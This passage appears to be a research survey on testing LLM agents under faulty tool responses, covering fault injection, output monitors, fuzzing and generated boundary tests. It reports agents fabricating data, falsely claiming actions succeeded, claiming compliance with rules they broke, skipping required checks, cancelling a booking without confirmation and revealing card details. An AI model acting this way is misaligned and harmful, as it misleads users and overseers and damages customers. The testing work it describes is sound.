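Six models also received the same false calculations as information from the user. The models adopted 40.2% of the calculations when they came from the tool and 1.8% when they came from the user. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool, but the gap suggests that models scrutinize a tool's output less than a person's claim.

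### Noticing a conflict and passing it on

Even if trusting the tool is reasonable, the agent can tell the user about a conflict. With web search and the code executor, agents that adopted false content included a warning in 4.2% of their answers. Most of the warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and excluding it, the rate was 1.5%.

Some of these agents had noticed a problem. The study includes full reasoning from two Qwen3 models. In runs where they adopted a false calculation, the models mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. The conflict figures may be too high, because that label also covers remarks about rounding and formatting. The correct-value figures are stronger evidence, because in those runs the model wrote down the right number before giving the wrong one.

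Agents can also fail to act on their judgment when a tool returns nothing useful. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result from a broken search tool irrelevant but kept searching until its budget ran out. Five of the seven agents tested stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions after judging five results in a row useless. Testers who measure only whether an agent detects a fault will therefore overestimate how well it handles the fault.

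### When a second look helps

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested whether agents recover from false tool responses when the true data remains available. In its benchmark, ToxicBench, an agent analyses small tables while a program alters the responses from the agent's tools. For example, the agent may ask which store had the highest revenue and receive the right amount, 450,000 dollars, with the wrong store's name. The agent can find this error by reading the original rows, but not by checking whether the amount is plausible.

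A GPT model succeeded in 92% to 99% of runs across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks when the tool responses were correct. False responses lowered its success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. Tao and Yin then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare several ways of checking tool responses.

| Method | Success with false responses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 16.9 seconds |
| Second attempt from scratch | 100% | 35.9 seconds |
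| Second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% | 33.6 seconds |
| Verification with a checklist | 97% | 39.8 seconds |

A plain second attempt did best, but the design favoured it because the program altered only the first relevant response, so the second attempt could read clean data. The automatic scorer may also partly explain the low score for verification. On a sample of 20 tasks, the scorer gave verification 80%, while human judges gave it 100%.

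Checking helped less when the program could also alter later responses. In 101 of 1,572 such runs, the agent adopted the false answer after checking it, and in 78 of those 101, every relevant check had also returned false data. A smaller experiment on 24 tasks isolated the effect of the evidence. Given fresh correct data, agents reached the right answer in all 48 second attempts and 47 of 48 reviews, but they never did so with either method when the data was still false.

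Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, found a similar pattern in mathematics when they altered one tool result per run on 31 problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 100% to 81.5%. Both returned to 100% when the harness required each agent to reconsider its answer before submitting it. With this requirement, however, each model wrongly flagged one correct tool result in 31 as suspect.

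Optional checks helped much less, with accuracies between 79% and 85%. Agents could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result but did so in only 7 of 54 runs. They used another tool, which checked results by a different mathematical method, in 19 of 55 runs. The final answer was right in 25 of the 26 runs where agents used a check, although they may have asked for checks mainly when the error was obvious.

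Both studies suggest that the harness should require a check, since agents often don't make one on their own. The perfect recovery rates in these studies apply to easy conditions. The mathematical problems were simple enough to solve without tools, and a repeated call returned the true result. If the shop's order database holds a wrong price, querying it again won't help, and the agent needs a separate record such as the payment company's.

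### Success messages for actions that did not happen

A false success message is especially harmful because the agent has no reason to try again. Command-line programs often produce one when they prompt for an answer, such as whether to delete a file, and nobody is there to respond. Yang, Yang and colleagues (*RECEIPT*, 2026) collected 158 such commands and checked what each one did. When the harness closed the program's input, 18 of 156 commands reported success without performing the requested action. Another 12 acted without the confirmation they normally require. Seven of the eight harnesses tested close the input when no terminal is attached.

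The researchers then gave five older open models 15 tasks in which a program needed an answer to a question before it would perform the requested action. With closed input, agents falsely claimed success in 34 of 225 runs. RECEIPT, the researchers' software, keeps the input open, detects when a program is waiting and shows the agent what the program is waiting for. This cut false claims to nine and raised completed tasks from 153 to 176. It also used about 80% more tokens, partly because agents had more to respond to.

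*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes networked services that return a success code after completing only part of a request, and others that complete the request but briefly continue to show the old data. The paper proposes a *postcondition check*, which reads the records after an action and returns true, false or unknown. For a refund, the check should verify the order number and the amount, because a record may exist but be incomplete.

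Mansoor and colleagues report fewer duplicate actions and similar task success with these checks. The comparison favours their method because they told the baseline agent to retry without checking. Their published procedure runs the check only after an ambiguous response and accepts success messages, but a refund agent should run it after success messages too.

An ambiguous reply can lead an agent to leave a task unfinished. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gave agents unclear replies to actions such as changing a record. When the action had taken effect, agents reached the goal in 67 of 180 runs, close to the 70 of 180 with normal replies. When it hadn't, they reached the goal in only 14 of 180. An agent has to repeat an action that didn't take effect, but repeating a completed one would create a duplicate. Testers should therefore run both cases with the same reply, because an agent that never retries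 will look safe if the tests include only completed actions.

### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that follows the agent and can ask it to revise its answer. After an error appears, a stronger model reviews each step and may suggest another approach. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor makes up to four checks:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs.
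2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. Code recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent received.
4. A model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

The monitor raised the rate of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, the rates were 54.7% and 13.4%. Code does most of the final checking because an earlier version, which asked a model whether an answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

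Most of the overhead comes from reviewing individual steps, which added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent itself took 11 steps. The monitor also made Claude Haiku 4.5 more cautious, lowering its correct answers by 5.7 points and its fabrications by 6.9 points.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where it reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It starts reviewing steps only after an error appears, and partial data doesn't produce one. The revenue report also passes the final checks, because recalculating the total from the rows the agent received gives 32,000 again. Code can check that an answer follows from the data, but checking that the data is complete requires another source.

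### Verification prompts and reliability labels

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes far fewer resources than a monitor but has a smaller effect. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but rose from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. An agent can't follow the instruction if it hasn't noticed that anything is missing.

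Yang and colleagues, in their study of overreliance, compared three instructions across six models.

| Adoption rate (%) | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 75.4 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| Compare the response with what you know | 67.6 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Verify conflicts with more tool calls | 70.0 | 35.2 | 30.4 |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0 | 38.0 | 38.6 |

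Asking the model to compare the response with its own knowledge worked best for web search and summaries, but it also made agents doubt true information. When the responses were correct, accuracy fell by 3.3 points for search and 4.4 for summaries. The instruction to verify conflicts caused almost no such drop, though it required extra calls. Neither instruction is enough by itself, since agents still adopted 70% of false search results.

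The researchers also attached reliability labels to the altered search results and told the models to consider the labels. Adoption was 70.3% with the label "Low" and 74.9% with "High", compared with 75.4% without labels or the instruction. Even a correct warning changed few answers, and a search provider could give one only if it knew which results were unreliable.

Further training gave little improvement. The most consistent method, which trained models to prefer responses that resisted false content, lowered adoption of that content by 1.1 to 4.7 points across three models.

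### Outcome monitors

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool response as it arrives instead of waiting for the final answer. The monitor learns simple rules, called *contracts*, from fault-free runs or public data. A contract might state that a price is positive, that an order has one of seven statuses or that a response repeats the requested order number. When a response breaks a contract, the monitor adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the note.

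On difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the monitor raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. On retail tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, it raised completion by 14 and 12 percentage points for two DeepSeek models. For one of them, the gain came entirely from tasks with impossible order statuses, where the agent completed 20 of 50 tasks with the monitor and 6 without it. When the payment didn't match the total price of the items, the agent completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the monitor.

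The improvement depended on the list of alternative tools. When the researchers removed the list but kept the warning, completion returned to the level without a monitor. Restoring the list added 11.4 points. This fits the results with visible errors, where agents also did better when the message included instructions for what to do next.

The monitor adds little cost because it needs no extra model calls. In one comparison, it raised cost by 7% and task completion by 15 points, while a second model that reviewed each proposed tool call raised cost by 498% and completion by 3.75 points. The monitor's false alarms can cause harm. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, it turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures, so the total number of completed tasks did not change.

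Contracts detect only the kinds of errors they describe. The monitor detected about 46% of faults based on real incidents and didn't improve task completion. It caught 83% of errors that broke a rule about a value, but only 22% of errors inside plausible text. The monitor didn't help with skipped commands either. When Yang and colleagues compared it with RECEIPT, agents completed 30 of 45 tasks with the monitor and 33 without it, and falsely claimed success six times in each case.

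### Detecting false responses from the model's own probabilities

A false response might be detectable by how unlikely the model finds its text. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured this with Qwen3-8B on retail tasks. For a response of *n* tokens, they calculated its *surprisal*:

surprisal = −(1/*n*) × log P(response | context)

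A higher value means the model assigned the text a lower probability. They calculated it once with only the tool schema as context and once with the whole conversation. The first calculation should reveal text that doesn't look like a normal response. The difference between the two values should reveal a normal-looking response that conflicts with something earlier in the conversation.

Failed calls were easy to recognise because their surprisal under the schema was higher in all 53 cases. A false payment identifier was detectable only when the true one had already appeared in the conversation. It raised the difference between the two calculations in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier had appeared, and in none of the six where it had not. A false order status raised the difference in 26 of 46 cases, little better than chance.

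The false status was also the most dangerous of the three. After a failed call, the model usually shifted towards reading the order again. The false status changed the model's most likely next action at 15 points in the tasks, never to checking the order and nine times to an action that would alter the shop's records. The study covers one small model and measures its next choice, not completed tasks, but the risk for a refund agent is clear. If a lookup wrongly reports that an order is eligible, the next call may send the money, so the harness should confirm the order's status from a separate record before it runs `issue_refund`.

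## Automatic generation of edge-case tests

A test generator searches for failures automatically, whereas in the experiments described so far, researchers decided in advance what would go wrong, such as a missing value, a timeout or a false order status. The generator proposes inputs, runs them and keeps those that make the agent fail or trigger behaviour that earlier tests missed. This can reveal edge cases that no tester thought of, but it also produces tests with no predefined correct answer.

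Test generators differ in how much access to the agent they require. Some use the tools' code, and others use the company's policy and database. Some use only the conversation, because a company that buys a support agent from a vendor may have access only to the chat window.

### Requests that crash a tool

The random strings that a fuzzer usually produces rarely resemble anything a customer would write. Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025), in *ToolFuzz*, solved this by fuzzing the tool first and writing the customer's request afterwards:

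1. A fuzzer calls the tool directly. It tracks how the tool's code handles the input, which reveals format rules such as a required prefix, and then generates values that follow those rules. It keeps the values that crash the tool.
2. The agent's model receives an instruction to call the tool with one of these values. If the model refuses, ToolFuzz drops the value, because the tool's description probably rules it out.
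3. A model writes a natural request that contains the value.
4. The agent receives the request. If the tool crashes again, ToolFuzz records a fault.

In one of the paper's examples, a map search tool rejects queries of 100 characters or more, but its description omits this limit. The fuzzer finds that long addresses crash the tool, and the model turns them into a request to locate a long string of addresses. The agent passes the whole string to the tool, which crashes.

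The ToolFuzz paper evaluates 32 public tools from LangChain, a software library for building agents, and 33 tools written by the researchers. It compares ToolFuzz with simply asking GPT-4o to write requests that would break each tool.

| Method | Requests tried | Requests that crashed a tool | Distinct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the tool's description | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 |
| GPT-4o, given the description and code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 |
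| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 |

All three methods found about the same number of distinct errors, but ToolFuzz needed far fewer requests. GPT-4o's requests crashed tools more often, mostly in the same ways. When GPT-4o was given only the tool's description, it produced about 300 crashes per distinct error, compared with 24 for ToolFuzz.

### Judging an answer without a reference

Wrong answers are harder to recognise than crashes because they can look right. To find them, ToolFuzz uses *metamorphic testing*, which compares the outputs for related inputs and so doesn't require knowing the right output. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) lists 191 relations between inputs and outputs that such tests can check in language tasks. One of the simplest is that paraphrasing the input should leave the output unchanged.

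ToolFuzz fills a template, such as "Find [A] near [B]", with synonyms and gives each version to the agent. When the agent looked for a grocery store near San Jose, the map tool returned nothing. When it looked for a supermarket near "SJ USA", the tool returned ten shops. ToolFuzz reports a fault only if all three of these checks fail:

- The agent makes the same tool call for every version.
- The tool returns the same response for every version.
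- The agent's answer resembles the one a model gives most often when it answers the requests itself. Another model scores the resemblance from 1 to 10.

ToolFuzz flagged 1,156 of 2,521 requests. The researchers inspected every flagged request and found 622 real faults and 534 false alarms, so 46% of the reports were wrong. Two other versions, in which GPT-4o wrote the requests and judged the answers, found only 11 and 15 real faults, and over 90% of their reports were wrong.

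The design of the checks may explain many of the false alarms. The first two compare exact text, so "San Jose" and "San Jose, CA" count as different calls even if the map tool handles them the same way. The third then has to separate real faults from harmless differences using a model's existing knowledge, which can include supermarkets in San Jose but not whether order 88213 has arrived. Milev and colleagues report that the model's answer is usually good enough even for tools with private data, but they chose public tools that need no access key.

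ToolFuzz's reports can help developers repair a tool's description. In response to a request for cancer research from 2020, a tool for searching medical papers returned an article from 2024. Its description didn't explain how to search by date, and adding the syntax fixed the problem. In a separate test, an agent using a command-line tool completed 21.5% of file tasks with the original description, 25.4% after GPT-4o rewrote the description unaided, and 30.4% after a rewrite based on ToolFuzz's findings.

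### What later generators added

ToolFuzz sends single requests and tests one tool at a time. *Agent-Testing Agent* (2025) describes a generator that reads the agent's code and holds whole conversations with the agent. A model scores each conversation, and the generator uses the scores to focus later tests on the agent's weakest abilities. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) uses a model to check for faulty descriptions by comparing each one with the tool's code, without running an agent. Researchers also use fuzzing to look for security vulnerabilities in agents, as in *ChainFuzzer* (2026).

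A generator that looks only for failures may keep finding the same one. *STELLAR* uses evolutionary search to concentrate on the kinds of message that have caused the most failures. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) extends it by also rewarding variety. Across five systems, the extended version found fewer failures than *STELLAR* but more types of failure, which is usually more useful to a developer.

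Other generators start from the company's rules. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to extract the five most important rules from an agent's policy, which gives up to 32 combinations of rules to challenge. For each combination, another model searches the database for records that make the situation possible. In one test, a customer wants to exchange a delivered water bottle for a hoodie. The agent should verify the customer's identity and then refuse, because the policy allows exchanges only within the same type of product.

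Using real records prevents a common defect in generated tests. An older generator that the researchers adapted for comparison produced a task for user U55201, who was not in the database. An agent would fail this test however well it behaved.

Even with real records, the criteria for success can be wrong. When people checked 20 runs that EdgeGen's automatic judge had marked as successful, only 6 of 10 airline runs and 4 of 10 device-management runs were correct. In the others, the criteria were wrong, the task lacked details, or the judge made a mistake. The sample is small, but it suggests that testers should check some passing runs as well as failures.

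### How AgentEval explores a closed agent

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentEval. Unlike EdgeGen, which needs the policy, the tools and the database, AgentEval needs only a chat window and a way to start a fresh session. It looks for workflow boundaries, such as identity checks and confirmations, which often take several turns of conversation to reach.

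AgentEval begins with 12 exploratory conversations of up to six turns each. One is about what the agent can do, two follow an ordinary task to the end, and one repeats an earlier request to check whether the agent handles it consistently. For the other eight, a model reads the earlier conversations and chooses something they haven't covered well.

A model then labels each turn with what the user did and what the agent did. "What is your reservation code?" and "Please provide the confirmation number" receive the same label because the agent does the same thing in both. Ordinary code then builds a *workflow graph* from these labels. Each node is an agent activity, and a link joins two activities if one directly follows the other in a conversation. One graph of an airline agent had 46 activities and 54 links.

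For the shop's refund agent, part of the graph might look like this:

`ask_for_order` → `show_order` → `request_confirmation` → `confirm_refund`

AgentEval goes through the nodes a few at a time and has a model write tests that disturb the conversation at each one. A test may skip a required step, give an incomplete or ambiguous value, or continue after the task has ended. To test `request_confirmation`, AgentEval would supply the order number and wait for the agent to ask for confirmation. It could then withdraw the request and check whether the agent still issues the refund.

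During each test, one model plays the customer and adapts its messages to the agent's replies. A separate model, the judge, reads the conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

### Boundaries and confirmed faults

The researchers tested four customer-service agents from τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench. They generated up to 50 boundary tests per agent and repeated the whole process five times. Another model, the auditor, had access to the agent's code, policy, database and tool calls, and checked the results. It counted a test as valid if the test concerned a real boundary, referred only to existing records and had criteria that agreed with the policy.

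| Agent | Valid tests | Distinct boundaries | Duplicates among valid tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 98% | 46.0 | 7% | 3% |
| Retail | 95% | 42.6 | 10% | 4% |
| Telecom | 96% | 38.8 | 19% | 4% |
| Banking | 89% | 42.4 | 5% | 7% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the agent behaved correctly but the judge returned a fail. These low rates depend on the auditor being right. Across all agents and repetitions, the auditor marked 81 boundary-test runs as real faults, but the researchers confirmed only 43 by hand. If the other 38 were all false alarms, the overall rate would roughly double, from about 4% to about 9%. The published averages imply about 115 fail verdicts on valid tests, so a little over a third of those verdicts correspond to confirmed faults.

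Some of the confirmed faults were serious. In one test, the customer asked to cancel a business-class round trip for two and withdrew the request in the next message, but the airline agent had already cancelled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. In another, a customer activating a replacement debit card gave the wrong last four digits, expiry date and security code, and the banking agent told the customer the correct ones.

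AgentEval also generates *functional tests*, which repeat tasks that the agent completed during exploration. These tests covered 72% to 95% of each agent's documented behaviours. The auditor marked 69 of the test runs, and 43 of those were confirmed as faults.

### Effect of the workflow graph

Lin and colleagues tested whether the graph helps by comparing AgentEval with three simpler ways of generating boundary tests from the same kind of exploration. The table shows the average number of distinct boundaries for each method.

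| What guides the generator | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 36.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 39.0 |
| Conversations and a randomly chosen turn | 31.2 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Conversations and a summary of the graph | 41.0 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 37.4 |
| Conversations, summary and a target node (AgentEval) | 46.0 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 42.4 |

The summary helped only with the airline agent, so most of the benefit comes from requiring tests at every node. The gain was clear for the airline and retail agents. For the telecom agent, the result differed from using only conversations by 0.6, much less than the variation between repetitions.

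Covering more boundaries didn't reliably uncover more faults. Across the four agents, AgentEval found an average of 8.6 confirmed faults per repetition, while the random-turn method found 7.8 despite covering the fewest boundaries. The number of distinct boundaries covered is therefore a better measure of how varied the tests are than of how well they find faults.

### Planted faults

Because the agents had few known faults, the researchers also planted some and measured how many AgentEval detected.

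| Planted fault | Detected on average |
|---|---|
| A wrong value or skipped check edited into a recorded conversation | 74.3 of 89 |
| A changed rule in the agent's policy | 28.0 of 32 |
| A tool that returns or writes wrong data | 17.0 of 29 |

Faulty tools were hardest to detect, especially in retail, where AgentEval caught an average of 3.4 out of 8. Sometimes the agent worked out the right value from the rest of the conversation, so the judge found no error. At other times the agent identified the bad data and transferred the customer to a person, which the judge marked as inconclusive.

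These results probably overstate how many faults AgentEval would find in practice. The researchers started with valid tests that the agent had passed, then planted faults those tests could reveal. This shows whether a relevant test detects a fault, but not whether AgentEval would have generated one.

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, used a stricter method. The researchers chose eight policy faults for each of two agents before running any tests on the faulty versions. AgentEval's tests detected five of the eight airline faults and two of the eight retail faults. The comparison with the earlier study isn't exact, because *AdaT²* used a new implementation of AgentEval with different models and no limit of 50 tests.

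### Validity, duplicates and cost

AdaT² is meant to correct a weakness in AgentEval's tests. A node such as `show_order` can involve several rules, and the graph doesn't specify what the agent should do under each one, so the model writing the test has to guess. In the later study, 22% to 36% of AgentEval's tests relied on general expectations that weren't in the agent's own rules, such as asking for a missing value.

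AdaT² extracts individual rules from the agent's replies, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class". It writes one test for each rule and creates more by applying 91 kinds of change, such as leaving out an input or setting a number to zero. With 126 rules, this gives 11,466 possible combinations of a rule and a change, but a run tries at most 400. A selection algorithm learns which changes tend to produce usable tests.

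The table compares the two methods. A test counts as supported if everything it requires of the agent follows from the agent's prompt, tool code or knowledge base. The same material defines the boundaries.

| Agent | Tests, AgentEval / AdaT² | Supported tests, AgentEval / AdaT² | Distinct boundaries, AgentEval / AdaT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 90 / 300 | 56% / 83% | 71 / 75 |
| Retail | 83 / 276 | 66% / 77% | 70 / 71 |
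| Telecom | 86 / 300 | 48% / 63% | 64 / 77 |
| Banking | 91 / 300 | 68% / 82% | 82 / 147 |

AdaT² wrote better-supported tests for every agent, but many of them repeated the same boundaries. For the airline agent, it wrote more than three times as many tests but covered only four more boundaries. The extra tests still had some value, since AdaT² detected all eight planted airline faults and four of the eight retail ones.

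In the agents without planted faults, AdaT² found 12 confirmed faults with 1,176 tests, and AgentEval found 6 with 350. AgentEval found more faults per test, but its reports were less reliable. A human expert confirmed all 12 AdaT² runs that the auditor had marked as faults, but only 6 of 13 for AgentEval.

The percentages of supported tests depend on the auditor. On a sample of 60 airline tests, the auditor agreed with the expert's validity labels 85% of the time, while two other models agreed only 65% and 67%.

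Both methods also tend to test only one side of a boundary. They tested both sides of less than a quarter of the boundaries they reached. If the only test of the refund limit is a request for 500.01, an agent that refuses every refund will pass. A tester can fix this by adding a request for 500.00.

Generating and running AgentEval's boundary tests took 0.6 to 1.8 hours per agent and about 1,100 to 2,100 model calls, including the exploration. Building the graph added almost no time. AdaT² also needs thousands of calls per run. For either method, checking the reports by hand may take more work than running the tests. The checking is an even bigger problem with ToolFuzz, which produced 1,156 reports of wrong answers, nearly half of them false.

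### Faults that never show in the conversation

A judge that reads only the conversation can't detect a fault that leaves the conversation unchanged. Lin and colleagues give the example of a tool that silently changes a refund amount. If the agent tells the customer it refunded 40 dollars, the test passes even if the shop paid 400.

Benchmarks with access to tool calls show that agents can skip steps without their replies showing it. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), 529 tasks specified which tool calls the agent had to make. For each of six agents, a judge accepted the reply in 23 to 40 runs where the agent had left out a required call or made it too few times.

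Checking the final records catches wrong refund amounts but can miss skipped steps. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in runs that passed an outcome check, an ordinary agent made 25.4% of its changes to airline records and 47.6% of its changes to retail records without first doing a lookup that the policy required. The agent may have reached the right result only because the skipped check would have succeeded. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that earned full marks even though the agent never confirmed that its cancellation had taken effect. The paper's tool found the omission by comparing the run with a predicted plan, which included looking up the user and the reservation again after the cancellation.

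The agent's own account is a poor substitute for these records. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long company handbooks, found that agents ended nearly every failed run by confidently claiming they had complied, often citing the sections they had broken.

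## What can distort the results of fault-injection tests

A failure rate from a fault-injection test depends on the agent, but also on what evidence the agent saw, how the tester scored the runs, whether the fault changed anything and which faults the tester chose.

### What the agent had seen when it went wrong

If an airline's tool falsely reports that it has changed a booking and the agent repeats this to the customer, the agent may have ignored evidence of the problem, or it may never have seen any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities in *SSCBench*, using retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran 120 cases, 30 for each of four fault types, on five agents built on two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. An agent received the faulty version of a task only if it had solved the task without the fault, which produced 1,191 runs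 with a fault.

The researchers first confirmed that an agent could contradict the false information in each case by using its ordinary tools. They then identified when four events occurred in each run:

1. The false information reaches the agent.
2. Enough evidence to contradict it appears in the conversation.
3. The agent first uses the affected fact, in a message or a tool call.
4. The agent first relies on the false version of the fact.

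The evidence may appear early, late or never. Looking up a fact doesn't count as using it. The table below covers each agent's first run of each case.

| Fault | What contradicts it | Evidence visible before first use | Agent adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | the outbound flight, in the same response | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | the payment identifier, in the same response | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
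| Wrong option for an ordered item | the shop's product record | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| Booking change reported but not made | the reservation, if the agent reads it again | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

(The adoption figure for item options leaves out control cases.)

The result for return dates reflects badly on the agents, which relied on the false date every time even though the evidence against it was in the same response. The adoption rate for the suppressed booking change was also high, at 72%, but that result means something different.

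| When contrary evidence appeared | Runs | Adopted the false success |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The 101 adoptions show that a false success message often affects what the agent says or does next. The agent saw contrary evidence at some point in 44 of those runs, but in 27 of them it had already used the false result when the evidence appeared. It relied on the message despite evidence it had already seen in the other 17, so counting all 44 would overstate how often it ignored evidence. The 17 should be compared with the 57 runs in which evidence arrived in time, a rate of 30%.

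In the other 84 adoptions, the agent hadn't checked in time. A postcondition check after every change could help in those runs, but it would do little for the 17 where the evidence was already in the conversation.

The fault also tested different things depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the result in all 29 of its runs, and adopted the false success once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the false success in all 30 of its runs, but it never saw the unchanged reservation, so its 100% adoption rate doesn't measure how it would treat contrary evidence.

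Small details of a test can change whether agents check. He and colleagues repeated 115 of these runs after removing a cue to read the reservation again. Agents reread it in 18 runs, down from 61 with the cue. Evidence arrived before first use in 54 runs with the cue and in none without it. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. Two testers could therefore report adoption rates of 66% and 100% for the same agents and fault.

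Agents that check may also be more careful in other ways, so the difference between the second table's rows may not be due entirely to the evidence. But a further experiment suggests that the evidence did matter. When the researchers made the stored reservation agree with the false message, adoption rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56.

Scoring only the agent's final position would change the results again. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 no longer endorsed the false success by the end. Of the 17 that saw it early and adopted the fault anyway, 14 still endorsed it. A late correction is better than none, but the customer may already have acted on the false report, for example by leaving for the airport.

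### How reliable the judge is

The agreement between Kaynar and colleagues' two model judges, 67% on types of behaviour and 94% on known answers, includes some luck. Judges can agree by chance, especially when there are few categories, and *kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. Kaynar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 for types of behaviour, which implies that the judges would agree on about 21% of runs by chance: (0.67 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.58. The comparison with known answers had only three possible verdicts, so chance agreement was higher, at about a third, but kappa was still 0.91.

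Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right. Both judges and the model that produced the published labels were Claude models, so all three may make the same mistakes. Human labels are a better test. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic graders with human verdicts on 450 agent runs in *Gaia2*, a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone. A language model judging alone agreed with people 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes. The benchmark's own verifier agreed with people 98% of the time, and 99% of its passes were correct. It compares every change the agent makes with a list of required changes, matches identifiers exactly and uses a model only for text whose wording can vary.

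The choice of judge model can also change how agents rank. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) used three models to check the same answers against lists of required facts. Each agent's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points between judges, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge.

Finding the moment at which an agent went wrong is harder still. In SSCBench, three people labelled 120 runs with faults, and a fourth settled disagreements. SSCBench then tested several automated methods on the 88 runs in which the agent had adopted the fault and people could identify the first error.

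| Method | Found the exact step of the first error |
|---|---|
| Model judge with the transcript, tool schemas and policy | 34% |
| The same judge, also told what the fault was and what would contradict it | 49% |
| Adapted version of AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures | 51% |
| Search for data that breaks rules learned from clean records | 0% |

The last method usually raised an alarm, and 51% of the time the alarm was within one step of the error. That may be close enough for debugging one run, but not for deciding whether evidence arrived before or after the error, because the evidence and the error can be a single step apart.

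These methods also tend to report adoption when an agent met a fault but didn't adopt it. The better-informed judge did so in 16 of 20 such runs and AgentRx in 16 of 30. False reports were less common on fault-free runs, at 5 of 32 and 8 of 39 respectively. AgentRx found only 9% of the adoptions in which contrary evidence never appeared, compared with at least 90% of the others. A tester who relied on it would miss most of the 57 runs in which an agent accepted a false success and never checked again.

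For their main results, He and colleagues used their own procedure, which collects every later reference to the affected fact and then classifies each one. It matched the human labels on adoption in 111 of 120 runs. In the 79 cases where both the procedure and the human labels located the first error, the step was the same in 75.

### Faults that change nothing

An injector can be switched on without affecting the run. In 118 of the 2,100 fault-injection runs in RetryRealistic, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. The partial-data fault triggered in 307 runs, but in 84 of them the injector had nothing to remove or alter because the call had returned a single row, an error or a web response without numbers.

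Kaynar and colleagues report a fabrication rate of 38.3% for partial data, or about 124 fabrications in 324 runs. This rate is probably too low because it includes 101 runs in which the agent didn't receive damaged data. If every fabrication happened in the other 223 runs, the rate would be 56%. Agents sometimes fabricate without a fault too, so the true rate probably lies between the two figures.

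A fault that rarely affects the agents' tasks can lower the average error rate for a whole test. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked seven open models to count records in a catalogue while its server silently mishandled queries in six ways. One fault made the server ignore the word "not". The tasks asked for records that met every listed condition, so the agents seldom needed that word, and only 6.2% of their answers were wrong under this fault. The average error rate was 88% for the other five faults, but the published average, which includes all six, is 74.0%.

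A fault can also change data that the task doesn't need. The same researchers altered order details in τ-bench and found that their method did no better than existing ones, because most of the faults were irrelevant to the task.

An injected fault may never trigger, may leave the tool's response unchanged, or may change a value the task doesn't depend on. A tester should record whether any of these happened in each run. Deleting the runs in which the fault had no effect can make comparisons between agents unfair, because agents choose their own tool calls, and one may trigger the fault mostly in easy tasks while another triggers it mostly in hard ones. It is safer to report results both for all runs and for the runs in which the fault took effect.

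### When a fault happens to clear

If faults occur at random, an agent may recover by luck. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *BENCH2ROBUST* (2026) that an agent that repeats every failed call looks robust whenever the next call happens to succeed. A more sensible agent may switch to another tool, hit a second random fault and fail.

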